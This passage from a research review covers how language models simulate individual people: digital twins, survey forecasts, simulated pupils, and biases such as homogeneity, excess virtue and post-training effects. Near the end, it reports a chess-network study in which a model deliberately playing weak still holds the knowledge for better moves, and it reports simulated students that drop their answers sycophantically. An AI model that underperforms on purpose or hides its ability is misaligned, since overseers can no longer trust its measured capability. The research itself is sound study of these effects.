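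| What the forecast used | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the distance from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Both, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

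Knowing someone's age, gender, race, ideology and party made the model only about one point better than a forecaster who predicted the same answer for everyone. The interviews helped a great deal, and this gain is hard to explain as copying answers from the transcripts, because Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. They estimate that the transcripts still state the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

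The gain did not extend to the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they were retested. Participants therefore played fairly consistently, but a two-hour interview about their lives did not help the model predict their choices. SimBench similarly found that models predicted groups' stated opinions better than their choices between gambles.

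### Digital twins on new questions

Using Toubia and colleagues' panel, Peng and colleagues compared twins with simpler simulations that used only demographic details, which the earlier study had not done. They ran 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including people's willingness to share a news article and their attitudes to hiring by algorithm. *Science Advances* later published the work, which had 1,784 participants according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all of one person's earlier answers in the prompt, about 128,000 characters of text.

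| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between models given a person's full data and models given demographic details. Giving a model hundreds of the person's answers about personality, reasoning and money improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person.

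An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure gives credit for predictions that are close. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75. Correlation measures whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers, so always saying 0.5 earns no credit. The twins' correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variance between people.

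Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. On a seven-point scale, one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4. With only demographic details, the model predicts 3 for both. With full data, it predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same (0.83), but only the full data put the two people in the right order. The results for the real question about lack of control were similar. Full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A twin like this may help to find which customers are more anxious than others, but it would be a poor guide to how anxious any of them is.

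Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with random sampling turned off. To find out how well any method could predict from the personal data, they trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using other participants' actual answers to the same question. Even with 650 people to learn from, the correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, but they matched the correlation of a model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on only about 75.

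So the low correlation between the twins and the people they represented may be due in large part to information missing from the questionnaires. Peng and colleagues also list five ways in which the twins distort behaviour, such as stereotyping, and these are harder to attribute to gaps in the data.

The results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues note that the original interview study correlated answers across questions for each participant. Such a correlation can be high without any knowledge of the individual, because some statements are more popular than others with nearly everyone. Accuracy also differs. Detailed personal data added 12 percentage points over demographic details in the interview study and 0.2 in the twin study. The data may have been more relevant to the predictions in the interview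 study. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, politics and work, as did the interviews and the other survey questions. Personality tests are less relevant to whether someone will share a particular article. However, Park and colleagues also used a much newer model and counted exact matches on most questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### Present beliefs and changes of mind

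*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how much a model can predict from personal data. A chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where), and 54 participants remained after quality checks. The model read a participant's interview on one topic and then answered two kinds of question. One kind concerned the participant's present beliefs, such as whether they think more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The other concerned a change in circumstances, such as how the participant would rate the cameras from 1 to 10 if the footage were kept for only two days and viewed only after an incident. An answer within two points of the participant's own counted as correct, or within one point on five-point scales.

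The best model without extra memory tools was right 77.4 per cent of the time on present beliefs. Always giving the majority answer scored 65.8 per cent, and participants who retook the test after two weeks matched 84.8 per cent of their own answers. The model closed about 61 per cent of the gap between the majority-answer score and the retest score. On changed circumstances, the best model scored 68.6 per cent, compared with 58.2 for the majority answer and 85.7 for the retest, so it closed about 38 per cent of the gap. The retest figures come from only 13 people and are uncertain by about five points either way. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

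When the models erred about changed circumstances, they usually failed to predict that a person's view would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a person's view would change. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the length of the interview. Using the full transcript instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on present beliefs by 5.2 points, though with so few participants this could be chance. Accuracy on changed circumstances moved by no more than one point at any length. The decisive reasons often came early in a conversation, and removing those exchanges lowered accuracy more than replacing later ones with unrelated text.

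When Li and colleagues replaced a person's interview with somebody else's on the same topic, GPT-4o's accuracy on changed circumstances fell from 63.1 to 39.3 per cent, about what it scored with demographic details alone (39.8). The model was evidently using what the particular person had said. But an interview with the right person about a different topic helped hardly more than demographic details did. On present beliefs, GPT-4o scored 58.6 per cent with the off-topic interview, 58.5 with demographic details and 74.7 with an interview on the right topic.

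Li and colleagues conclude that models match statements within a topic without inferring how the person reasons. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that someone's views on cameras are only weakly related to their views on zoning. In that case, a close friend would fail the same test. Measuring how well people who know the participant can predict that person's views on one topic from their views on another would help settle the question.

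### Long sequences of actions

All these tests ask isolated questions. A simulation of someone's day has to produce many actions in a row, and each simulated action becomes part of the history from which the model picks the next. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, write the step as

aₘ ~ π(· | σ₁ … σₘ₋₁, o₁ … oₘ₋₁, e, p)

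Here aₘ is the next activity, σ the earlier activities with their times, o what the agent has observed, e the environment and p the description of the person. Small errors can add up, because if the model wrongly has the simulated person skip lunch, its predictions for the rest of the afternoon are based on the missed lunch. If a day has about 27 changes of activity and the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 25 per cent, even if one mistake does not make the next more likely.

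Cheng and colleagues filmed a shared office for a working week and coded what people did into six activities, such as using a computer, talking or eating. They then simulated the five people who appeared most on camera. Descriptions of the people made little difference to accuracy. The divergence between real and simulated use of time (0 is a perfect match) was 0.21 when the model had only a name and pronouns, 0.24 when it had a profile the person had written, and 0.22 when two real days were added as examples.

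Replacing the model's choice of activity with statistics from the person's own record did work, cutting the divergence to 0.01. The statistics were how often each activity followed another, how common it was at each time of day, and how long it lasted. They came from the same days that served as the standard, so the result shows that the method can reproduce a known routine, but not that it can forecast a new day. The method also produced too many changes of activity. Real days had about 27, and the simulated ones had 38 more than that, while simulations that relied on the model's own choices had 11 to 15 too few. Cheng and colleagues studied five people in one office, which is too few for general conclusions, and did not measure how fast errors build up.

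Language models have difficulty predicting even a person's next action from a real history. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of logs from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, averaging 8,143 actions per user. Each model received a user's actual history and had to predict what the user would do with the next video, advertisement or product. Because the history was always real, errors could not accumulate from one prediction to the next. Even so, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 overall.

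Giving the models more of a user's history did not reliably improve their predictions beyond about 32,000 tokens. But when Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions to their origins, more than 60 per cent depended on something the user had done over three days earlier, and 82 per cent involved more than one part of the app. In one case, a search for a brand led to a purchase twelve days later. The models were given this information but could not pick it out from thousands of other actions.

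### Which information helps

These results suggest that what matters most is whether the data bear on the question, and Wang and colleagues measured this directly. For each item in a person's profile, they calculated how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer that the model has to predict:

I(a; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are, and I(a; Y) is the part of that entropy removed by knowing attribute a. The ratio I(a; Y)/H(Y) is 0 if the attribute is useless for the question and 1 if it settles the answer. Typical values were between 0.01 and 0.02, so most attributes revealed almost nothing. The most informative fifth of the attributes accounted for about half of the total information, and the least informative half accounted for between 15 and 22 per cent. A profile with half of the attributes contained about 45 per cent of the information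 if they were picked at random, but around 80 per cent or more if informative ones were favoured.

On party preference and attitudes to immigration, but not on religion, the models' accuracy followed the amount of information in the profile more closely than the number of attributes. The calculation of information treats each attribute separately, so two that reveal the same thing count twice. Working out in advance which attributes are informative also requires people's answers to the target question, which a small pilot survey could supply.

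Shortening the data reduces accuracy surprisingly little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they turned the transcripts into bullet points, accuracy was 68.7 per cent, so the model was relying mostly on the facts and hardly at all on how people phrased them. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

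### When individual and group accuracy diverge

Wang and colleagues added attributes to profiles in steps. In 26 per cent of those steps, individual accuracy and the match with the group's distribution diverged: one improved while the other got worse.

In a question on immigration, for example, 31 per cent of people chose "quite good". The largest Qwen3 model predicted this answer for 35 per cent of people when given an eighth of the attributes, and for 44 per cent when given a quarter. With more attributes, it predicted more individuals' answers correctly, but the total variation distance from the real distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The reverse happened with posts about the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. The model had put too many people in the category of amused bystanders. More information reduced this excess and brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one,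 but the model put fewer people in the right category.

The restaurant example shows why this can happen. If 80 per cent of customers keep quiet and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the best guess for each customer is "keeps quiet". That guess is right 80 per cent of the time, but it predicts that nobody complains. A model that instead picks 80 per cent of the customers at random to answer "keeps quiet" for, and answers "complains" for the rest, gets the group's proportions right, but its accuracy for individuals is only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent.

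The best single guess for a person with profile x is the answer with the highest probability p(y | x), whereas the group's distribution is the average of p(y | x) over everyone in it. Counting only each person's most likely answer leaves the less likely ones out of the group's total. A model can serve both purposes if it reports an accurate probability for each answer. A researcher can then average the probabilities to describe the group, or choose the most likely answer as a guess about Maria.

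## Why do simulated people come out too alike and too well-behaved?

Simulated people resemble each other too much, even when the model draws its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. They also tend to be better informed, more reasonable and kinder than the people they stand for. Peng and colleagues sorted the errors of their digital twins into five distortions: too little individuality, stereotyping, unequal accuracy across social groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

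### The five distortions of digital twins

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the distances between them. The twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 away from the answers the same model gave with no personal information and 0.132 away from those it gave with demographic details alone. They conclude that the model's default answers outweigh the data about the person, and that the twins depart from those defaults mostly along demographic lines. The news release on Scimex describes this as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one.

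The distances alone are weak evidence of stereotyping. If the data contain little information about a question, a good forecaster stays close to the group's average, while people's real answers scatter widely around it. Even the best predictions possible from the data could then be closer to the demographic predictions than to the real answers. The small standard deviations are harder to excuse, because each twin was supposed to answer as one person would, so the twins' answers should vary as much as people's do.

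Accuracy also differed between social groups. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. It predicted higher accuracy for people with more education and income, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may partly come from the accuracy measure, which gives credit for near misses. People with moderate views probably answer near the middle of a scale more often, so cautious predictions, which also fall near the middle, would score well for them.

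The twins were ideologically biased towards both humanity and technology. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online targeting less intrusive. When they rated ideas for creativity, they gave lower scores to those that came from humans.

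On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one. They probably reproduced the irrational choice where the training text describes it and otherwise chose more rationally.

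These errors are hard to foresee. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The human effect fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of their predictions in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside it in three.

### People who cannot get a puzzle wrong

When asked how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, many people answer 27, although a hole contains no dirt. Psychologists use such questions to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) gave two four-question tests of this kind to 473 adults and to seven populations simulated by four models. The prompt for each simulated person stated their personality traits, how much they enjoyed effortful thinking and their level of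 cognitive reflection.

The simulated people described themselves as instructed, and the assigned traits accounted for between 74 and 96 per cent of the variance in their questionnaire answers. But every person simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on both puzzle tests, even those described as the least reflective. Only 8 per cent of real people got full marks on the newer test. With Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, between 49 and 82 per cent of the simulated people got full marks. Weatherhead and colleagues picked these three models because they had made human-like mistakes in preliminary runs, so a random choice of models would probably have given less human-like results.

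Most of the remaining people in those three populations got no more than one question right. Scores in these populations therefore varied more than human scores did, but few simulated people scored between one and three, the range that included most real people. A population can have a large enough standard deviation and still have the wrong distribution of scores. The simulated people were again too alike in written decisions about a restaurant booking and a medication. Weatherhead and colleagues coded 15 behaviours, such as which sources a person planned to consult. In every simulated population, between 8 and 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common than among real people.

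### More virtue and less malice

Wu and Shi (2026) report in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that simulated people are also unusually charitable when they judge others. Their main scenario comes from a study by Brotzeller and colleagues. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents then rate twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, covering duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

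The human ratings came from 125 people who read about the events as if they had learned of them directly and 742 who read as if they had heard of them later. Wu and Shi compared these with ratings from 200 simulated respondents for each of Bauer's four choices, with ages, genders and student status sampled to match the human respondents. They tested the open model Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also had results from an earlier study of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many scale points separated the simulated ratings from the human ones when Bauer reported the fraud.

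| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five models from the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Intent to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

The Claude models' ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's, except that they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher when Bauer went to the newspaper. Gemma rated both duty and concern for others lower than people did when Bauer kept silent, so the bias is not a general tendency to rate kindly.

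The difference was larger in free text. In a similar story about an insurance company, people explained in their own words why an employee named Stephan acted as he did. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of them, depending on what Stephan had done, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Such a wish appeared in at most 1 per cent of Gemma's completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was 7 per cent or less.

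This bias towards good behaviour matters when predicting harmful agents, because they seldom announce their motives. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people in some position mean harm, and that they are five times as likely as the rest to commit a certain suspicious act. After seeing the act, a forecaster who starts from 10 per cent should put the probability of ill intent at 36 per cent, while one who starts from 1 per cent would reach only 5 per cent. The grudge experiment suggests that a model will play or predict a villain well enough if the description states the bad motive. The risk is greater when the description leaves the motive open.

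Wu and Shi did not ask any model to act as a harmful person, so this is an extrapolation from judgements about whistleblowers. The human ratings also don't show what whistleblowers want. A model that judges Bauer charitably could therefore be closer to the truth about his motives than the human raters are, and still be wrong about how people judge him.

### Missing voices and incomplete descriptions

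Some proposed causes have better evidence than others. Training text contains more writing by some kinds of people than by others, which could explain why twins of educated and well-off people are more accurate. Peng and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that missing text is not the whole explanation. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) had base models write life stories in response to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". He matched these stories to real survey respondents by demographics and put them in the prompt before the survey questions. On Pew Research Center surveys, this brought the answers closer to the human distribution than other ways of describing a person did, including for under-represented groups. If a better description improves the simulation of a group, the model must have learned more about that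 group than a short profile brings out.

A short description leaves most of the person open. By Kang and colleagues' formula, this should make simulated people more varied, because the less the text reveals, the more kinds of people should appear. They come out alike only if the model fills every gap in the same way. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning does this by making the speaker's personality largely independent of the preceding text. If Maria's description leaves open whether she is a stickler or an avoider, a base model should make her an avoider in some runs. A tuned model may give her the same patient, articulate personality in all of them.

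Adding facts about the person does not reliably help. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Before each record they inserted what they knew of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This barely changed the accuracy of the predictions for either base or tuned models, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. Stating the participant's age did not help even in experiments on development, where age does influence behaviour.

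### What post-training removes

The evidence is strongest for post-training, because researchers can compare a base model with the tuned model made from it. Binz and colleagues did this for three open model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, measuring how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Instruction tuning made the fit worse by an average effect size of 0.11, and training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse by 0.14. Both effects were small but appeared in almost every comparison.

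The gap is growing. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models became better at predicting people. The gap was widest for language tasks and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would explain why some simulated people always solve puzzles correctly.

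Binz and colleagues found that models predicted participants' actual choices less often after post-training. Post-training must therefore also change which answers the models rate as most likely, because if it only raised the probability of each model's top answer, that answer would match the participant's choice at least as often as before. This fits the results from SimBench, where post-training improved predictions on questions people agree on and worsened them on the most divided ones.

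Kang and colleagues used a different test on seven pairs of base and tuned models. A well-calibrated model of human conversation should assign a real person's next message about the same probability as a message it writes itself. The base models came close to this, but the tuned models assigned very high probability to their own messages and much lower probability to the human ones.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. On one collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, tuned Llama models predicted the users' messages better than base models did. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, was 53.5 for the smaller base model and 20.8 for its tuned version, and 40.9 and 36.3 for a larger model. Base models may do badly here because they have had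 no training on the chat format. After further training on users' messages, the models that started as base models had lower perplexity than those that started as tuned models.

### The Assistant behind the character

Post-training also gives a model its Assistant persona, and the model keeps some of that character's habits when it plays somebody else. Real users of a chatbot make vague requests, leave out details and stop when they have had enough. Naous and colleagues found that when GPT-4o plays a user, its messages are cooperative and well structured. Its opening messages also differ less from one another, scoring 74 per cent on a measure of diversity, compared with 94 per cent for real users.

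A simulated user who writes like an assistant makes the assistant's work too easy. Naous and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on real users' messages, and its messages were as varied as people's. GPT-4o succeeded at coding and mathematics problems 74.6 per cent of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 per cent of the time when UserLM-8b did.

Wu and Shi trained linear probes on Gemma, using short texts that state why someone acted. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. Wu and Shi then compared each probe's reading with the rating the model was about to give, on a scale where 0 stands for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 for texts that state the motive itself. When Bauer reported the fraud to the compliance office, the probe read 0.05 on concern for others, but the model's rating was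 0.79. On duty, the figures were 0.69 and 1.18. The model's ratings expressed more virtue than the probe readings did, as one would expect if a polite Assistant were giving the ratings.

The lack of malice has a different cause. For intent to harm, the probe reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe therefore found no evidence that the model internally represented Bauer as more malicious than its rating indicated. The reading was no higher in Gemma's base version, which counts against the idea that post-training removed such a representation. Wu and Shi could examine only one small model in this way, and a linear probe may miss information that the network stores in another form.

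A developer can use a base model for variety and a tuned model to counter the base model's tendency to drift off topic. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, the base model writes several candidate messages and the tuned model picks one without rewriting it. This method gave the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

### Training on human choices

Centaur, first presented in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known attempt to correct these errors by further training. Its training data contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than cognitive models designed for the individual tasks. Binz and colleagues found that the training also improved its fit to human responses in Psych-201 experiments outside the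 training data, by an average effect size of 0.28. This gain is larger than the usual loss from post-training, though Binz was also the lead author of the paper that introduced Centaur. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built digital twins with Centaur than with GPT, possibly because Centaur is built on an older Llama model.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that predicting a person's next choice is a much easier test than behaving like the person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. If the same model plays by itself, it will stay with its first machine for all hundred rounds.

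Centaur had a milder form of this problem. Namazova and colleagues tested it on a task where the better machine changes halfway through, using a simple learning model in place of people. Centaur predicted the learning model's next choice more accurately than the ordinary Llama model did, but when it played alone it adapted less well than the learning model, and in some runs it never switched. Another task used real participants, who explored more when they had more rounds left to use what they learned. Centaur predicted their choices well but did not show this pattern in its own play, although the task was in its training data. In a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, it failed to adapt to new rules much more often than people do.

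Other critics question what Centaur has learned. Pirolli calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that its success reflects patterns specific to the dataset. Researchers can ignore this dispute if they only need predictions for familiar experiments, but it matters when they simulate untried ones, where those patterns may not hold.

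### Chiron

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* introduced a more ambitious model, Chiron, in November 2026. Its developers trained a version of Qwen3.6 on three kinds of data at once: psychological test scores, about 1.07 million answers and choices by individuals, and the results of 63 social science experiments. Journals rarely publish each participant's answers, so the developers constructed respondents for the experiments. They took answers from various language models and changed as few as possible to make the averages, standard deviations and effects match the published ones. The training data paired the same experimental text with many different answers, so Chiron could reduce its error only by giving each answer a probability that matched how often it appeared.

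The developers tested it on 15 other experiments, against the unmodified Qwen model and three frontier models: Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Sol.

| Measure | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the right direction (out of 42) | 90.5% | 78.6–83.3% |
| Correlation with the real effect sizes | 0.87 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Average error in Cohen's d | 0.22 | 0.80–3.90 |
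| Real effects that came out significant | 20 | 29–31 |
| Null results that came out non-significant | 14 | 2–5 |

The advantage in predicting the direction of effects is three to five effects out of 42, and the advantage in predicting their size is much greater. Among the other models, unmodified Qwen had the smallest error in Cohen's d, 0.80, while the errors of the three stronger frontier models ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. The paper attributes this to heavier post-training, which it says reduces the variation between simulated participants and so inflates Cohen's d. This is plausible, but those models also differ from Qwen in many other ways, and a few studies with almost no variation could account for much of the average error.

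Chiron is more cautious than the other models, which exaggerate effects. It produced far fewer false positives, but it also missed about ten real effects that the others found. It was right on 34 of the 53 significance tests, while the other models were right on 31 to 36. Chiron was therefore no better at deciding whether an effect exists than the models it was meant to improve on.

Chiron predicted individuals correctly 50 per cent of the time, averaged over 29 types of data, compared with 38 to 42 per cent for the other models. On the four types that its developers had left out of this part of the training, it scored 39 per cent and the others 31 to 37. Much of its advantage therefore depends on having seen other people's answers to the same kind of questionnaire. Chiron also still understated the differences between people. When it estimated people's personality traits from their Reddit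 posts, its scores varied only 57 per cent as much as the writers' own, compared with 52 per cent for unmodified Qwen and about 40 for the frontier models.

### Realistic variety makes single guesses worse

Training a model to reproduce the full variety of human answers can make its guesses about individuals less accurate. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from the simulation company Semilattice, cites work by Kolluri and colleagues for this trade-off. The restaurant example showed the same trade-off, and a short calculation gives its size for numerical answers.

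Suppose the best possible predictions from people's profiles have a correlation of r with their numerical answers, which have a standard deviation of σ. The predictions then have a standard deviation of only rσ, and the typical size of their errors is

σ√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.3, the predictions vary 30 per cent as much as the answers do, and the typical error is 0.95σ. To make the simulated people as varied as real ones, the model has to add random variation of its own to each prediction. This variation is unrelated to whatever makes the real person depart from the prediction, so the two add up, and the typical error becomes

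σ√(2(1 − r²))

That is 1.35σ, or about 41 per cent larger, and the correlation with people's real answers falls from 0.3 to 0.09. Researchers who select models for their accuracy about individuals will therefore tend to choose ones whose simulated people are too alike. Selecting for a realistic population instead makes the guesses about its members worse.

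## Can a model predict agents that are more capable than it is, or that have never existed?

Researchers could check all of these simulations against real people, but alignment proposals often need predictions that are harder to check. A designer might want to know what a wise adviser would recommend, which outputs an ideal overseer would reject, or how another AI system will act. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest, for example, showing a model that a researcher has started a project and having it predict what an observer would see a year later. They think such methods could produce work at or slightly above human level.

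### Playing a child or a novice

To imitate a ten-year-old accurately, a model must avoid using most of what it knows. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested this with 750 reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had answered. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who may not always be right. The real pupils got 68.7 per cent of their answers right on average, while the simulated pupils got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent right.

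The models' few mistakes also matched poorly with the questions real pupils found hard. Balog and Bakken calculated the share of correct answers to each question and compared it with the real pupils' share. The correlation was 0.895 for a second group of real pupils, but only 0.24 to 0.33 for the simulated pupils. Random guessing did better, at 0.41, probably because guesses succeed least on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest.

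Lowering a model's average score is easier than making it fail the questions that pupils fail. When Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils', the correlation with the pupils' results dropped to nearly zero. They then limited the model's memory by having it note at most four facts from the text and answer from these notes alone. This brought the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to within about 3 percentage points of the pupils', but the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. When the model instead saw the question first and noted two relevant facts, the correlation rose to 0.45, but the average score was still 24 points too high.

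Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, also checked which wrong answers simulated pupils choose. They used ten open models to simulate school classes of mixed ability answering 631 American mathematics questions. When they combined the three best models, the simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. But the most popular wrong answer was the same in the simulated and real classes on only 31 to 47 per cent of questions. With four or five options per question, picking a wrong answer at random would match the real classes' most popular one 25 to 33 per cent of the time.

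Models that were worse at mathematics often predicted question difficulty better. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74 per cent of the questions, reached a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest pupils, while Qwen2.5 32B solved 93 per cent and reached 0.51. A weak model may struggle with some of the same questions as pupils, in which case its success doesn't show that it can suppress its own ability. Asking models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly gave correlations close to zero, although direct questions work better than simulation for opinion surveys.

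### Keeping up a misconception

Simulated pupils also tend to abandon their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven open models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer. The model then received feedback that addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, the score is

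F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student who changes their mind only for the right reason would score close to 1. On arithmetic problems, the largest model corrected itself in 96, 94 and 93 per cent of cases, for a score of about 0.02. The prompt did not state the misconception, which made the task harder. But when Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before any feedback, several gave a fitting explanation and then dropped it anyway. Training on examples of selective correction raised one small model's score by 0.56. The score compares models with an ideal student, and real students may also give in to a teacher who simply tells them they are wrong.

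Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, simulated pupils using detailed profiles of what each pupil understands and misunderstands. They collected moments when a simulated pupil had shown a teacher more knowledge than its profile allowed, and reran them. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 again showed too much knowledge in 62 per cent of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 90 per cent when the prompt included the conversation so far. These rates do not show how common such violations are, because the study reran only cases that had already gone wrong.

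More capable models generally violated the profiles less often, but in the Norwegian study they were no more realistic. The descriptions may explain the difference. A model that follows instructions well can follow a list of misconceptions, but when told only to be a "fifth-grader", it has to infer what a child would fail to understand.

### Does a simulated novice lose the knowledge?

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a network that plays a weak agent. They used Maia-2, a chess network (not a language model) that predicts the moves of human players with a given rating. They selected positions in which it makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 facts about the position, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal state. Their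 accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The internal state therefore already contained the information needed for the better move, but the network had not used it. The figures apply only to the selected positions, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. If language models do, a model's poor performance in character is not evidence that it lacks the ability to do better.

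Chess also shows that a network can learn to make human mistakes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of the moves in a large set of human games and improves on Maia-2 across a wide range of ratings. Both networks learned from millions of recorded moves labelled with the players' ratings, whereas a language model usually gets only a sentence telling it to be a beginner. Kang and colleagues report that base models can reproduce typical human errors, although knowledge that the simulated person would lack affects their output too. The researchers are exploring a method in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and the base model may use the fact only that often.

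### The limit on imitation and an exception

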